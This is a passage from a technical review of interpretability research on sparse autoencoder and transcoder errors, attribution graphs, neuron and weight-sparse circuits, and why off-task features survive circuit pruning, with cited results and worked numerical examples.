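The same reader suggested repeating the ablations with the error split into two parts, following Engels and colleagues. Their method, from 2024, finds the matrix B that best predicts the error from the original activation x:

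linear error = B x

nonlinear error = ε(x) − B x

Missing features should mostly end up in the linear part of the error. If the dictionary lacks a direction u that is present in amount c, the error contains c u, and a linear function of x can estimate c. Encoder distortion often depends on x in a more complicated way. In the shrinkage example from the first section, with a penalty of 0.4, amounts of 0.1, 1.0 and 2.0 leave errors of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.2. No straight line fits all three points exactly, but one can come fairly close, so the split is only approximate.

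Engels and colleagues fitted the linear map B on 150,000 activations from Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1 models and tested it on 97,000 others. It explained between 15% and 72% of the variation in the error, depending on the SAE. The share fell as the dictionary grew, as expected if larger dictionaries learn some of the missing features. Uniform shrinkage would also make the error linear in x, but the predicted error would then point in the same direction as x. The cosine similarity between the two was only about 0.5, so B must reflect something besides shrinkage.

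They then chose a Gemma 2 9B SAE whose error divided into two parts of about equal size, and trained a new SAE on each part to look for features.

| | Linear error | Nonlinear error |
|---|---|---|
| Share of variance the new SAE left unexplained | 54% | 59% |
| Interpretability of the new features | about 5 points higher | about 5 points lower |

The differences are in the expected direction but small. If the linear part consisted mainly of ordinary features that a larger dictionary would capture, one might expect the new SAE to explain more than 46% of it.

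Both parts also affected predictions on ordinary text. Engels and colleagues added one part at a time back to the reconstruction and measured how much of the lost accuracy returned. Each part recovered accuracy roughly in proportion to its size, though the linear part may have recovered slightly more. This result doesn't show which part matters for verb agreement, and the Gemma-2-2B experiments did not separate the two.

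Another test used a slower, more accurate method to choose feature activations without changing the dictionary. This reduced the total unexplained variance by 3% to 5% but left the nonlinear part almost unchanged, so inaccurate activations from the encoder seem to cause little of the nonlinear error.

In the other test, Engels and colleagues tried to predict the error at layer 20 from the SAE reconstructions of the components that feed into it, which explained at most about 10% of the error. If errors were mostly unfinished features built from features that earlier SAEs already capture, the figure should arguably be higher. But the regression was linear, and it did not use earlier errors as inputs, so it would miss a feature that passes from one error node to the next, the pattern Kutsyk and colleagues thought they saw in the Gemma circuit.

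### Comparing errors with random noise

Gurnee's experiment gave early evidence that the size of an error is a poor guide to its effect. It replaced an activation in GPT-2 Small with either its SAE reconstruction or a random vector at the same distance from the original. The two replacements changed the model's predictions by different amounts, even though their errors were the same size.

In the residual stream, the reconstruction changed the predictions 2.2 to 4.5 times as much as random noise did, measured by KL divergence, which is zero when two sets of probabilities are identical. For attention outputs, the ratio was only 0.9 to 1.7. Errors at different positions in a text might reinforce each other while random noise cancels out, so Gurnee also changed a single token, and the ratio for that token was still above 2. The gap also remained after correcting for the shorter length of the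 reconstructions.

Readers of the post questioned the comparison because most random directions may have little effect on a model with hundreds of dimensions, which would make a random vector an unusually gentle change. Engels and colleagues cite two follow-up studies that used a more realistic baseline, a step along the difference between two real activations, and found that the gap disappeared.

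SAE errors thus seem to be about as disruptive as ordinary differences between activations. Unlike most random noise, they lie in directions the model responds to. This would be true if the errors contained features the SAE missed, features it only partly learned, or the part of a known feature's strength that it failed to reconstruct.

### How much damage removal does at different layers

Later tests show that the effect of removing an error depends heavily on the model, the layer and the SAE. In *When Can We Trust the Sparse Lens?*, Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal (2026) replaced the residual stream of Llama-3-8B with its SAE reconstruction at one layer at a time. The loss gap in the table is the average difference in prediction loss between the original model and the altered one.

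| Layer | Loss gap (bits) | Prompts with the same most likely token |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 10.42 | 0.8% |
| 12 | 6.84 | 14.7% |
| 20 | 3.45 | 36.2% |
| 30 | 0.92 | 67.0% |

The original model's loss was 5.3 bits, and guessing uniformly among all tokens would give 17.0. With the reconstruction at layer 4, the loss was 15.7, so the model was hardly better than a uniform guess.

An early error could do more damage because it is worse to begin with or because more layers amplify it. Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal compared the two versions of the model after each further block of layers. At layers 4 and 8, the difference was noticeable at the start and grew severe within one or two blocks. At layers 24 to 30, it began small and hardly grew. Late reconstructions were therefore more accurate, and their errors were amplified less. The layer made little difference in GPT-2 Small, so this pattern does not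 hold for all transformers.

The near-total failure at layer 4 looks more like distortion than a few missing concepts, because a model that had lost some of its features should still predict common words and punctuation reasonably well. But the test kept only the 64 strongest features at each token, even in SAEs that were not necessarily designed for such a limit. The limit may have caused part of the damage, and the SAEs might do better with their own encoders.

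Differences in setup also offer an explanation for the contrast with Gemma-2-2B, where errors before layer 10 hardly mattered. Kutsyk and colleagues changed the errors only at the last token and mostly replaced them with their averages, whereas Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal removed the errors altogether. Averaging keeps the part of the errors that is shared across sentences, and later layers may need that part to function normally.

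Removing an error can improve predictions. In *ScopeSAE* (2026), the model predicted the next token better with the SAE's reconstruction than with the original activations. The error was almost perpendicular to the gradient of the prediction loss, with an absolute cosine of about 0.01. Adding the perpendicular part of the error back to the reconstruction raised the loss by 0.33.

A circuit should explain what the original model does, including its mistakes, so better predictions here don't show that the reconstruction is more faithful. The result also shows a weakness of gradient-based scores. A change perpendicular to the gradient has no first-order effect on the loss, so attribution patching would have scored this part of the error at about zero, although its actual effect was clearly larger.

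Gradients estimate effects more accurately when the change in activation is small. In the Gemma circuit, Kutsyk and colleagues found an almost perfect correlation between the estimated and true effects of residual errors at the two most important positions. They swapped errors between two nearly identical sentences, which usually changes an activation much less than deleting the error does. A low estimated effect is therefore reasonable evidence that an error doesn't distinguish the two sentences, but weak evidence that deleting it would have little effect.

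### Keeping the old error

Attribution graphs raise the opposite problem, because they keep the old errors when a researcher changes a feature.

*Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin* (2026) tested interventions in graphs of SAE features. It combined the exact values of the downstream features after an intervention with the error from before it. The resulting output differed from the true output by 0.269 logits on average. When the study also used the new error, it reproduced the intervention's effect almost exactly.

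A graph could therefore predict every downstream feature perfectly and still get the output wrong. Changing the difference between two tokens' logits by 0.269 multiplies their odds by e^0.269, or about 1.31. This is enough to reverse a close decision between "is" and "are", but it would rarely matter when the model is confident. The result also means that the errors respond to changes in the features, so at least part of the error is part of the computation that the graph is meant to describe.

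### What a large share of error means for a whole graph

Some graphs, such as the one for the scrambled malware request, depend so heavily on error nodes that there is little else to study. In that graph, the error nodes hide what triggered the refusal. Claude 3.5 Haiku may have recognised the request with concepts that the CLT never learned. It may equally have used familiar concepts, such as one for malware, that the CLT failed to detect because the spelling was so unusual. The graph would look the same in either case, so the amount of error is not evidence that the model used an exotic mechanism. A restoration test like the one in Gemma-2-2B would not distinguish these explanations either, because restoring the refusal features would probably bring back the refusal whatever the errors contain.

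A large share of error could be a useful warning sign even if it explains nothing. Zhao, Koishekenov and colleagues (2026), in *Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph*, trained a classifier to detect faulty steps in the written reasoning of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. They replaced the model's MLPs with transcoders, made an attribution graph for each step, and gave the classifier statistics about the graph, including the total and average influence of the error nodes, the number of active features, the strength of their activations and the density of the connections.

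The table gives the classifier's AUROC, the probability (as a percentage) that it ranks a random faulty step as more suspicious than a random correct one. Random guessing scores 50. The baselines use the model's output probabilities or its raw activations.

| Task | Graph statistics | Best baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Boolean logic | 75.9 | 58.8 |
| Arithmetic | 92.5 | 76.5 |
| School maths problems | 70.2 | 62.6 |

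The graphs contain information about whether a step is correct, but how much of it comes from the error nodes is unknown. Zhao and colleagues removed statistics only in whole groups. On arithmetic, leaving out the statistics on node influence and activation lowered the AUROC from 92.5 to 88.3, the largest drop for any group. To catch 95% of the faulty steps, the classifier had to flag 49% of the correct ones instead of 37%. This group includes many statistics, and the remaining ones may partly make up for its removal, so these figures don't isolate the contribution of error influence.

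Error influence might help for at least two reasons. One is that models are more likely to make mistakes on unusual inputs, which transcoders reconstruct badly, so error influence would measure how unfamiliar the problem is. Another is that faulty steps may use computations that the transcoders don't capture. The experiments in which Zhao and colleagues corrected mistakes don't distinguish between these explanations, because they changed the activations of features. In one experiment, the model multiplied too early in an expression with nested brackets, and switching off a single feature related to multiplication led it to the right answer.

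The signs of faulty reasoning also differ between tasks. A classifier trained on arithmetic had an AUROC of 57.0 on the school maths problems, below the best baseline. If error influence indicated faulty reasoning across tasks, and the classifier relied on it heavily, the classifier should have scored higher.

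## Comparisons between dictionaries, neurons and sparse models

Error nodes are hard to interpret, so researchers have tried to shrink them with better dictionaries or avoid them by building circuits from units that need no reconstruction, such as neurons. Better dictionaries leave less error, but that is weak evidence that their features are the ones the model uses. Circuits of neurons still leave out most of the model and need a cut-off to be readable.

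### Larger and cross-layer dictionaries

The biggest gain came from letting features write to several layers, as cross-layer transcoders (CLTs) do. On a single prompt, the replacement score was 0.61 for a CLT and 0.37 for per-layer transcoders. Ameisen and colleagues found that CLTs also did better on average over many prompts. CLTs shorten the paths and make missing features less harmful. When a chain of per-layer features passes on the same concept, one missing feature breaks the trace.

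Adding features helped too, with diminishing returns. The smallest CLTs had 300,000 features, and the largest had 10 million for the 18-layer model and 30 million for Claude 3.5 Haiku. The largest Haiku CLT left nearly twice as much error as the largest for the 18-layer model (21.7% against 11.5%), even though it had three times as many features and more of them were active on each token (235 against 88). Ameisen and colleagues also trained the larger dictionaries for longer, so size alone may not explain the gains.

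Larger dictionaries can make a graph harder to read, because their features become more specific. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Haiku completes with "during" and looked for a feature active on all of them. They found none, and features became less general as the CLT grew. An analyst who wants a single node for "say 'during'" has to assemble it by hand.

Researchers from Anthropic, Decode, EleutherAI, Goodfire and Google DeepMind repeated the comparison on open models in *The Circuit Analysis Research Landscape* (2025). CLTs generally beat per-layer transcoders on GPT-2 and Llama 3.2 1B, even with equal parameter counts, though the gap was not dramatic.

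Lindsey and colleagues also gave per-layer transcoders a skip connection, which is a linear map from a layer's input to its output. This lowered the reconstruction error but generally didn't improve the replacement score. They suspect that the skip connection passes on errors from earlier layers, which still count as errors in the graph.

In another experiment, they fine-tuned a transcoder for GPT-2 to bring the replacement model's predictions, without error nodes, closer to GPT-2's.

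| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| KL divergence from the original predictions | 0.33 | 0.20 |
| Unexplained variance | 0.226 | 0.23 |
| Replacement score | 0.723 | 0.705 |

The predictions improved, but the graphs came to depend slightly more on errors. Draye, Palit and colleagues (2026), in *CLT-Forge*, tried optimising the replacement score directly and got unstable, noisy results. When they trained CLTs for GPT-2 and Llama 3.2 1B in the usual way, the replacement scores were about 0.8 and completeness was about 0.95, although the CLTs explained only 70% to 80% of the variance. The prompts and models differ too much to rank these scores against those of Ameisen and colleagues, but graph scores can evidently be high even when the reconstruction error is fairly large.

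Graphs built with better dictionaries still need a pruning threshold. For a graph of a given size, Lindsey and colleagues got the best replacement scores by training a transcoder with about 5 to 10 times as many active features as they wanted in the graph, then pruning the extra ones. Training the transcoder to be as sparse as the final graph worked less well.

### Good reconstruction with the wrong features

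A dictionary can have a low error because its features are wrong. Suppose a model represents plural nouns with a direction p and humans with a direction h, where p and h are orthogonal unit vectors. It represents "keys" as p, "teacher" as h and "teachers" as p + h. In the training text, 80% of nouns are like "teachers", 10% like "keys" and 10% like "teacher". An SAE can learn two features but activate only one per word. The table gives the squared error for two possible dictionaries.

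| Features | "keys" | "teachers" | "teacher" | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "plural" and "human" | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.80 |
| "plural" and "plural human" | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.05 |

The second dictionary has a much lower error because the two properties usually occur together. But on "The teacher", its "plural human" feature activates at half strength and adds 0.5p, which pushes the model towards "are". The error node cancels this with −0.5p. A graph would show a plural feature for a singular subject, and the correction would have no label.

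If the SAE can activate two features at once, the correct dictionary has no error on any of the three words. *Sparse but Wrong* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2025) describes this problem in SAEs with too few active features, which reconstruct better by mixing correlated features than by learning the true ones. The dictionary with the lowest error at a fixed, low number of active features can therefore be the wrong one.

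*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) tested SAEs on synthetic data, for which the true features are known. The SAEs reconstructed the data well but recovered almost none of those features, so good reconstruction alone does not guarantee correct features. The test does not give a failure rate for language models, because real activations may be easier or harder than the synthetic data.

Nobody has a list of a real model's true features, but researchers can check whether two training runs find the same ones. Shabalin and Piotrowski trained pairs of transcoders on layer 22 of Gemma 3 4B that differed only in their random starting values. They counted a feature as repeatable if the other transcoder had a feature whose encoder and decoder directions both had a cosine similarity above 0.7 with its own.

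| Features in the dictionary | Repeatable features | Their share of all feature activations |
|---|---|---|
| 32,000 | 9,800 | 29.6% |
| 128,000 | 16,500 | 21.6% |
| 1 million | 22,000 | 13.7% |

A dictionary about 30 times larger found only about twice as many repeatable features, and these made up a smaller share of the activity. Many of the other features had stayed close to their random starting directions. This may depend on the training method, because most active features in a transcoder trained differently had moved away from their starting directions. A feature without a match in another run isn't necessarily wrong, since two runs could divide the same concept in different ways. But a graph that relies on such features could look quite different after retraining.

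The features can also miss how concepts are related. Lindsey and colleagues point to evidence that transformers represent numbers on a helix and add them with trigonometric operations, but attribution graphs for addition contain separate "lookup table" features for different combinations of inputs. The transcoder may give the right output for each sum without showing the structure that the sums share.

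### Circuits of neurons

Circuits of neurons need no error nodes, but those in Marks and colleagues' experiments were far larger than feature circuits. Arora and colleagues eliminated this size difference by using different neurons and scoring them differently.

Arora and colleagues built circuits from the MLP's hidden neurons instead of its output coordinates. Each hidden neuron adds its own direction to the output, and that direction can involve all the coordinates, so one active hidden neuron in Gemma-2-2B can cause small changes in up to 2,304 of them. A circuit may therefore need hundreds of output coordinates to represent the effect of a single hidden neuron. This would explain why the switch made circuits about 100 times smaller in both Gemma-2-2B and Llama 3.1 8B.

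With integrated gradients, hidden neurons still gave somewhat larger circuits than SAE features. Arora and colleagues attribute this to the scoring method, which can be noisy in deep models, and replaced it with relevance patching (RelP). RelP scores a neuron v as

RelP(v) = Δv · ∂m/∂v

where Δv is the neuron's change between the two inputs. The gradient comes from a simplified model in which the attention patterns and normalisation denominators are fixed, as in a local replacement model.

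The MLP needs a further correction. In Llama, a hidden neuron's value is g · σ(g) · u, where g and u are linear functions of the input and σ is a function with values between 0 and 1. RelP treats σ(g) as a constant. If σ(g) = 0.9, g = 2 and u = 3, the neuron's value is 5.4. Multiplying g and u by their gradients gives 5.4 for each, a total of 10.8, which counts the neuron twice. RelP therefore halves the gradient at this step so that the scores add up to 5.4. RelP needs one backward pass instead of the ten that Arora and colleagues used for integrated gradients.

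With RelP, about 200 neurons were enough for nearly perfect faithfulness and a complement score close to 0, averaged over the four kinds of sentence. For comparison, Llama 3.1 8B has 458,752 MLP neurons at each token position. SAE circuits were about equally sparse, even though they could include error nodes. Hidden neurons also did well with single sentences instead of pairs and with zero ablation instead of mean ablation. The SAEs for Llama were fairly small, with eight times as many features as activation coordinates, but in Gemma-2-2B larger SAEs did not give noticeably smaller circuits.

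RelP's advantage may be limited to small units such as neurons. On a benchmark for circuits of whole attention heads and MLPs, its average distance from perfect faithfulness was 0.08, the same as that of a simple form of attribution patching.

A neuron circuit still has a remainder, made up of all the neurons outside it. Its nodes are only MLP neurons, so it also doesn't explain how attention determined which information to move. Researchers still have to choose a cut-off for including neurons. For the question "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?", Arora and colleagues kept neurons whose score was at least 0.5% of the summed logits of the five most likely answers. This left 257 neurons. They selected 23 of these by hand and sorted them into groups such as "Texas" and "say a capital". Changing the activity of a group altered the model's answer in five of six cases.

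The edges are harder to reduce. Arora and colleagues started from the 1,000 highest-scoring neurons, with up to 500,000 possible edges, and needed about 10% of the edges to reach a faithfulness above 0.8. They say a reasonably comprehensive circuit still has too many neurons for a person to interpret easily.

### Pruned neurons against transcoders

Ameisen and colleagues had also compared neurons with transcoders, and the neurons did worse on every measure. But they first set all neurons below an activation threshold to zero, choosing the threshold so that the remaining neurons were about as interpretable as the features of their smallest dictionaries. This creates a reconstruction error that the full set of neurons does not have. Arora and colleagues object that the comparison should have included all the neurons and used attribution scores to decide which ones matter.

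Shabalin and Piotrowski kept the thresholding but added a correction to the output. They retained only the most strongly active neurons in each MLP, typically 32 to 128 per token, and treated a neuron's positive and negative activations as separate features. Without correction, these neurons reconstructed the MLP output very badly in Gemma 3 4B. After the researchers trained a linear map to correct the output, the predictions were closer to the original model's than with transcoders, although the reconstruction error remained higher. The pattern held in other models. Further corrections reduced the reconstruction error without improving the predictions, so part of what transcoders reconstruct may have little effect on the model's behaviour.

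The comparison favours the neurons in one respect, because Shabalin and Piotrowski trained the linear map partly to match the original model's predictions but did not correct the transcoders in the same way. In GPT-2, fine-tuning a transcoder for this purpose had reduced its KL divergence from 0.33 to 0.20, so some of the neurons' lead may come from the extra training. In attribution graphs with 10 to 100 active units per token, the neurons had lower replacement scores than the transcoders that Google DeepMind trained for Gemma, but not lower than another type of transcoder. Keeping every neuron gives a score of 1, but the graph is no longer sparse.

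Graphs built from transcoder features and graphs built from neurons often contain nearly the same nodes. Shabalin and Piotrowski call a transcoder feature a "neuron feature" if its read and write directions both closely match those of one neuron. About two thirds of the way through the Gemma 3 models, neuron features accounted for 58% of feature activations in the 1B model and 83% in the 27B model. In the last third of the layers, they made up at least 40% of the nodes in attribution graphs for all but one of the transcoders tested. Removing their contributions in an arithmetic task reduced Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy from 94.3% to 30.6%.

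Transcoder features represented some specific concepts more cleanly than neurons did. Shabalin and Piotrowski looked for units that detect particular pairs of words, such as "social security". The best transcoder feature responded most strongly to the right pair in 75.6% of cases, while neurons almost never did. When Gemma 3 4B translated the Russian word for "red", three neurons with several unrelated meanings were active. Transcoder features each combined a few neurons and represented "red" more cleanly. It is less certain whether the model itself uses these cleaner units.

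Cross-layer features may be especially doubtful. In CLTs for Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B, features that relied more on writing to later layers tended to match individual neurons less closely. Shabalin and Piotrowski see this as preliminary evidence that the cross-layer connections don't follow the models' original computation.

### Models trained with sparse weights

Another approach is to train a model that is easier to describe. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained small transformers on Python code and set all but the largest weights to zero after every training step. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 is nonzero, so each neuron connects to few other parts of the model. These models need no separate dictionary, and their circuits have no reconstruction error.

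To find a circuit, Gao and colleagues trained a mask that keeps as few nodes as possible while reaching a task loss of 0.15, which corresponds to a probability of about e^−0.15, or 86%, for the right answer. They mean-ablated the other nodes, using averages over the training text. Across 20 simple tasks, the sparse models' circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models with the same overall prediction loss. Ablating only the circuit severely impaired performance, so the circuits were necessary as well as sufficient.

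One circuit, with 12 nodes and 9 edges, determines whether a string closes with a single or a double quotation mark. One neuron detects an opening quotation mark, another distinguishes the two types, and an attention head carries the type to the end of the string. The main components have 41 edges to the rest of the model, so 32 of their connections are not part of this explanation. Only some of the nodes have the same meaning throughout the training text.

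A circuit for closing nested lists allowed a more demanding test. The circuit averages a signal from opening brackets over the preceding text, which suggested that a long list would dilute the signal and the model would write too few closing brackets. The full model made this mistake, as did ordinary models of similar ability, which is good evidence that the explanation applies beyond the pruned circuit.

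The loss target replaces a pruning threshold, and a stricter target gives a larger circuit. The mask left some unnecessary nodes, which Gao and colleagues removed by hand. They studied only three circuits in detail, chosen because they looked simple, and each took about one researcher-day. More complex tasks still involved nodes with several functions.

Weight-sparse models also need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as ordinary models of similar ability, and Gao and colleagues do not expect the method to produce frontier models. To explain an existing ordinary model, they trained a sparse model alongside it, with "bridges" that translate activations between the two. When they changed the sparse model's node for the type of quotation mark and translated the change to the ordinary model, that model became much more likely to use the other type. A similar test for predicting a colon had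 a weaker effect. Each bridge is a learned approximation, much like an SAE, so using a sparse model to explain another model reintroduces reconstruction error.

### Explaining attention as well

Low reconstruction error in the MLPs does not help if the important step is in attention. Ameisen and colleagues give the example "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", which Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "Sally". The graph has edges from the earlier "Sally" to the answer, but does not show that the model attended to it because it followed "Aunt". On a multiple-choice question about the end of the Second World War, the graph traces the answer "B" to the letter B in the prompt without showing how the model recognised 1945 as correct. Fixed attention patterns don't create error nodes, so a graph could have a completeness of 1 and still omit the main step.

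Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, added explanations of attention patterns to attribution graphs. Before normalisation into a pattern, the score with which position q attends to position k has the form

score = x(q)ᵀ M x(k)

where M combines the attention head's weights for the two positions. If each activation x is a sum of features and an error, the score becomes a sum over pairs. With 100 active features at each position, one head has 10,000 feature pairs to consider for every pair of positions, so some cut-off is unavoidable. Errors also matter twice. If features carry 90% of the relevant signal at each position, feature pairs account for only 0.9 × 0.9, or 81%, of the score.

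Making attention itself sparse reduces this complexity. *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) trained GPT-2 further to make its attention sparse, then compared attribution graphs for the sparse and original versions on ten prompts. To cover 90% of the attention effects in the graphs, the sparse version needed 16.1 times fewer pairs of positions and 3.4 times fewer heads. The graphs still used CLTs, with replacement scores above 0.8, so they also contained MLP errors. The sparse version's graphs explain the retrained model, which may not use the same attention mechanisms as the original.

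Complete Replacement Models, from the OpenMOSS team at Fudan University, instead replace both attention and MLPs with sparse features. *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition* (2025) introduced the attention replacement, Lorsa, which has thousands of small attention heads. Each head writes along a single direction, and only a few heads are active at a time. Neuronpedia's *Circuit Tracing with Interpretable Attention* lets users make attribution graphs for Qwen3-1.7B and see which features, or pairs of features, led a Lorsa head to attend to a particular word.

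For the "Aunt Sally" prompt, such a graph could in principle include the missing link to the earlier "Aunt". But Lorsa is a learned approximation of the original attention layer, so it adds its own reconstruction errors, and the extra nodes and feature pairs also require pruning.

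## Why off-task features survive pruning

Larger dictionaries and extra nodes for attention change what a graph can contain, but pruning rules still select nodes by ranking their influence on the output. A feature's relevance depends instead on how a person would state the task, for example as "choose the verb form that agrees with the subject". Pruning rules use only a metric and some prompts, not such a statement, so they keep apparently irrelevant features that affect the metric and remove obviously relevant ones that hardly affect it.

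An off-task feature is therefore not necessarily an error in the graph, and the right response to it depends on why it is there.

### Kinds of off-task feature

Some features look irrelevant because the model solves the task in a way nobody intended. Marks and colleagues trained a classifier to tell professors from nurses, using biographies in which every professor was a man and every nurse a woman. They judged 55 of the 67 features in its circuit irrelevant to profession, and many of the circuit's features detect gendered pronouns or names. Pruning was right to keep these features, because gender does influence the classifier's answers, and a graph without them would hide that reliance on gender, which is the most important fact about the classifier.

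Other features are necessary but generic. When Claude 3.5 Haiku computes a sum such as 36 + 59, features for "this is a math problem" are active. The model presumably needs them, but they would be just as active on 12 + 30, so they can't explain why the answer is 95. Which features count as generic is a matter of judgement. Ameisen and colleagues discuss features for being inside an acronym in their acronym graphs, though these play much the same role.

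A feature can also have several meanings, only one of which is relevant to the prompt. The 18-layer model completes "Fact: Michael Jordan plays the sport of" with "basketball", and one of the features active on the name responds more strongly to the word "synergy". Ameisen and colleagues grouped it with the other Michael Jordan features because it shares the one aspect relevant to this prompt. The grouping makes the graph easier to follow, but a feature writes in the same directions whenever it is active. If the model also uses this feature for something connected with "synergy", that part of its output is present here too, and the group's label doesn't show it.

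Labels can also make a relevant feature look irrelevant. On the prompt "The National Digital Analytics Group (N", three features respond to the word "digital" in different contexts. The acronym needs only the initial D, but a reader might think these features are about technology. Marks and colleagues noticed that crowdworkers often labelled features by topic ("text about politics") and overlooked grammar ("plural nouns"). A plural-noun detector labelled by topic would look out of place in a circuit for verb agreement, even though the circuit needs it.

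Finally, a dataset can mix two mechanisms. Marks and colleagues built circuits for thousands of behaviours, which they found automatically by clustering passages that produced similar internal activity in Pythia-70M. In cluster 475, the next word is always "to". One group of features responds to words that "to" can directly follow, as in "They were excited to", and another responds to objects that come before "to", as in "They asked us to". Both groups affect the output, largely by separate routes. In cluster 382, which contains numbered sequences, the circuit combines general features that promote the successors of many different numbers and letters with narrow features that respond only to a repeated pattern around one number, such as the 3 in a list of chapters.

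Averaging keeps both mechanisms in the circuit. The node threshold for cluster 475 was 0.25, so if each mechanism handled half of the passages, a feature with an effect of 0.6 on its half would average 0.3 and stay. On any one passage, much of the circuit would look irrelevant. Splitting the dataset would solve this, but both clusters looked like single behaviours until Marks and colleagues examined their circuits.

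### How the choice of inputs changes the circuit

The schools feature from the first section has no effect with paired inputs but can have a large effect when its value is replaced with zero. The example below compares it with two features for grammatical number, using "The teacher" as the clean input and the metric m = log P("are") − log P("is"). It assumes m is linear in the features and text about schools happens to favour "is" slightly.

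| Feature | Activation on "The teacher" | Activation on "The teachers" | Change in m per unit | Effect with paired inputs | Effect of setting it to zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Singular noun | 2.0 | 0 | −0.8 | 1.6 | 1.6 |
| Plural noun | 0 | 1.5 | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0 |
| Schools | 3.0 | 3.0 | −0.3 | 0 | 0.9 |

At a node threshold of 0.5, each method keeps two features. The paired circuit contains the singular and plural detectors, as a person would expect. The single-input circuit contains the singular detector, but has the schools feature in place of the plural detector. Neither circuit is wrong, because the paired one explains why the model treats the two sentences differently, while the single-input one explains what supports the model's preference on one of them.

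An attribution graph describes one prompt, so it is closer to the single-input case. The schools feature can rank high in it, but the inactive plural detector cannot appear.

The metric also affects which off-task features survive. A feature that predicts a verb might add 2 to the logits of both "is" and "are". Setting it to zero would not change the difference between the two log probabilities, so the feature would have no effect on m. But when Marks and colleagues have only single inputs, they often use −log P of the correct token. If "is" has a probability of 0.4, "are" 0.1 and all other tokens together 0.5, removing the verb feature lowers the probability of "is" to about 0.10 and raises the metric from 0.92 to 2.35. An effect of 1.4 would easily pass the threshold.

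Pairing can also remove features that a person would consider essential. Li and Subramani studied multiple-choice science questions by pairing each one with a copy that lists the answers in a different order. In these models, the activations at each token depend only on that token and the ones before it. If the question comes before the answers, the activations on the question's words are therefore identical in both versions, so every feature at those positions scores exactly zero. The circuit can show how the model arrives at the letter B, but it omits the features that represent the science in the question.

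Pairing doesn't remove every generic feature either, because even a slight difference in a feature's activation between the two inputs can give it a nonzero score. In Li and Subramani's experiments with SAE features in Gemma-2-2B, between 10,700 and 31,100 of the 425,984 features had a nonzero score on each example.

Ameisen and colleagues instead use prompt pairs to find inactive features that matter. To study how Claude 3.5 Haiku recognises famous people, they compared prompts about Michael Jordan with prompts about the invented "Michael Batkin", and looked at features active on at least one prompt of each pair. This brings in features that a single graph would miss, but it doesn't filter out features equally active on both prompts.

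### How specific circuits are to their tasks

If many features in a circuit are generic, the circuit for one task should also matter for others. Li and Subramani tested this by ablating one task's circuit and measuring accuracy on another task. They used six tasks:

- two-digit addition
- Boolean logic
- naming the right person in a sentence
- multiple-choice questions about the colours of objects
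- easy science questions
- hard science questions

The models were Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 3B, each with and without instruction tuning, and Qwen3 4B. As in the overlap results, a task's circuit contained the nodes that ranked in the top 10% on at least half of 1,000 examples. Li and Subramani set these nodes to zero and measured accuracy on 200 new examples per task. For each task, they calculated

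specificity gap = accuracy lost from ablating its own circuit − average accuracy lost from ablating each of the other five circuits

A gap near zero means that the task's own circuit matters no more to it than the others do.

| Nodes in the circuit | Five models, integrated gradients (points) | Five models, relevance patching (points) | Gemma-2-2B, integrated gradients (% of original accuracy) |
|---|---|---|---|
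| Attention heads and MLP blocks | 0.7 | 5.4 | −0.2 |
| MLP neurons | 29.4 | 26.8 | 29.7 |
| SAE features | – | – | 28.3 |

Circuits of whole components were hardly specific to their tasks. In Llama 3.2 3B, the six circuits shared 17 components, of which 14 were MLP blocks and three were attention heads. One of these heads mostly attended to the beginning-of-text token. Components found in only one of two circuits were not very specific either, except those for addition. Ablating those removed 95% of the accuracy on addition and 25% of the accuracy on the other tasks.

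The experiment with SAE features is closest to a sparse feature circuit. Li and Subramani placed an SAE with about 16,000 features after each of Gemma-2-2B's 26 layers. They kept the errors at their original values and ablated only features. The average circuit had 226 features, about a tenth the size of the neuron circuits, and was about as specific as they were. The gap averaged 28.3% across the six tasks, but it was almost zero for Boolean logic and naming the right person and averaged about 42% for the other four.

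Even for those four tasks, ablating another task's circuit reduced accuracy by 26% to 31% on average. Ablating a task's own circuit reduced accuracy to zero on addition and by 55% to 72% on the three multiple-choice tasks.

This second loss could come from deleting shared generic features or from the general damage of deleting any features. Li and Subramani also ablated random sets of features, matched in size to each task's own circuit. Their figures imply that the multiple-choice tasks lost at most about 15% of their accuracy under random ablation, while addition lost at least 25%. Shared generic features could therefore plausibly explain the loss on the multiple-choice tasks. The loss on addition may be no more than general damage, although the sets differed in size.

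The average also hides differences between the other tasks. The easy and hard science questions come from the same benchmark, and Li and Subramani found that their neuron circuits overlap. If ablating the circuit for the easy questions removed 65% of the model's accuracy on the hard ones, and ablating each of the other four circuits removed 20%, the average would be 29%. Much of the apparent lack of specificity would then come from two tasks that are nearly the same. Marks and colleagues found that their circuits for verb agreement across a relative clause and across a prepositional phrase share over 85% of their features, which is good evidence of a common grammatical mechanism. A low specificity gap indicates generic features only if the tasks being compared have little else in common.

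The clearest candidates for generic features came from sentences such as "Bilbo and Frodo spoke in Rivendell before Bilbo gave Sting to", where the answer is "Frodo". At least half of the examples shared 256 features, but ablating these features left accuracy at 100%. Ablating each example's top 10% of features lowered the log probability of the correct name by 12 to 20. Li and Subramani conclude that the shared features represent the sentence template, while the features that select the name differ between examples.

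If so, averaging kept the template and removed the part of the mechanism that answers the question. But the evidence is indirect. The individual sets were roughly 4 to 12 times larger than the shared one, so we would expect them to do more damage. The model could also have become less confident in the right name without changing its first choice. The errors, which made up as much as 53% of the variance at one layer, still carried information from the original sentence.

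Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Skill Path*, tried to separate a target skill from everything else in a circuit. They argue that real text almost always involves other skills, and that a circuit built from it includes them. Some passages meant to test copying, for example, may also contain arithmetic. The experiments used GPT-2 Small and more than 10,000 samples of three skills:

- **Previous token.** The model uses information from the token just before the current one.
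- **Induction.** After "A B … A", the model predicts B.
- **In-context learning.** The model follows the pattern of examples in the prompt.

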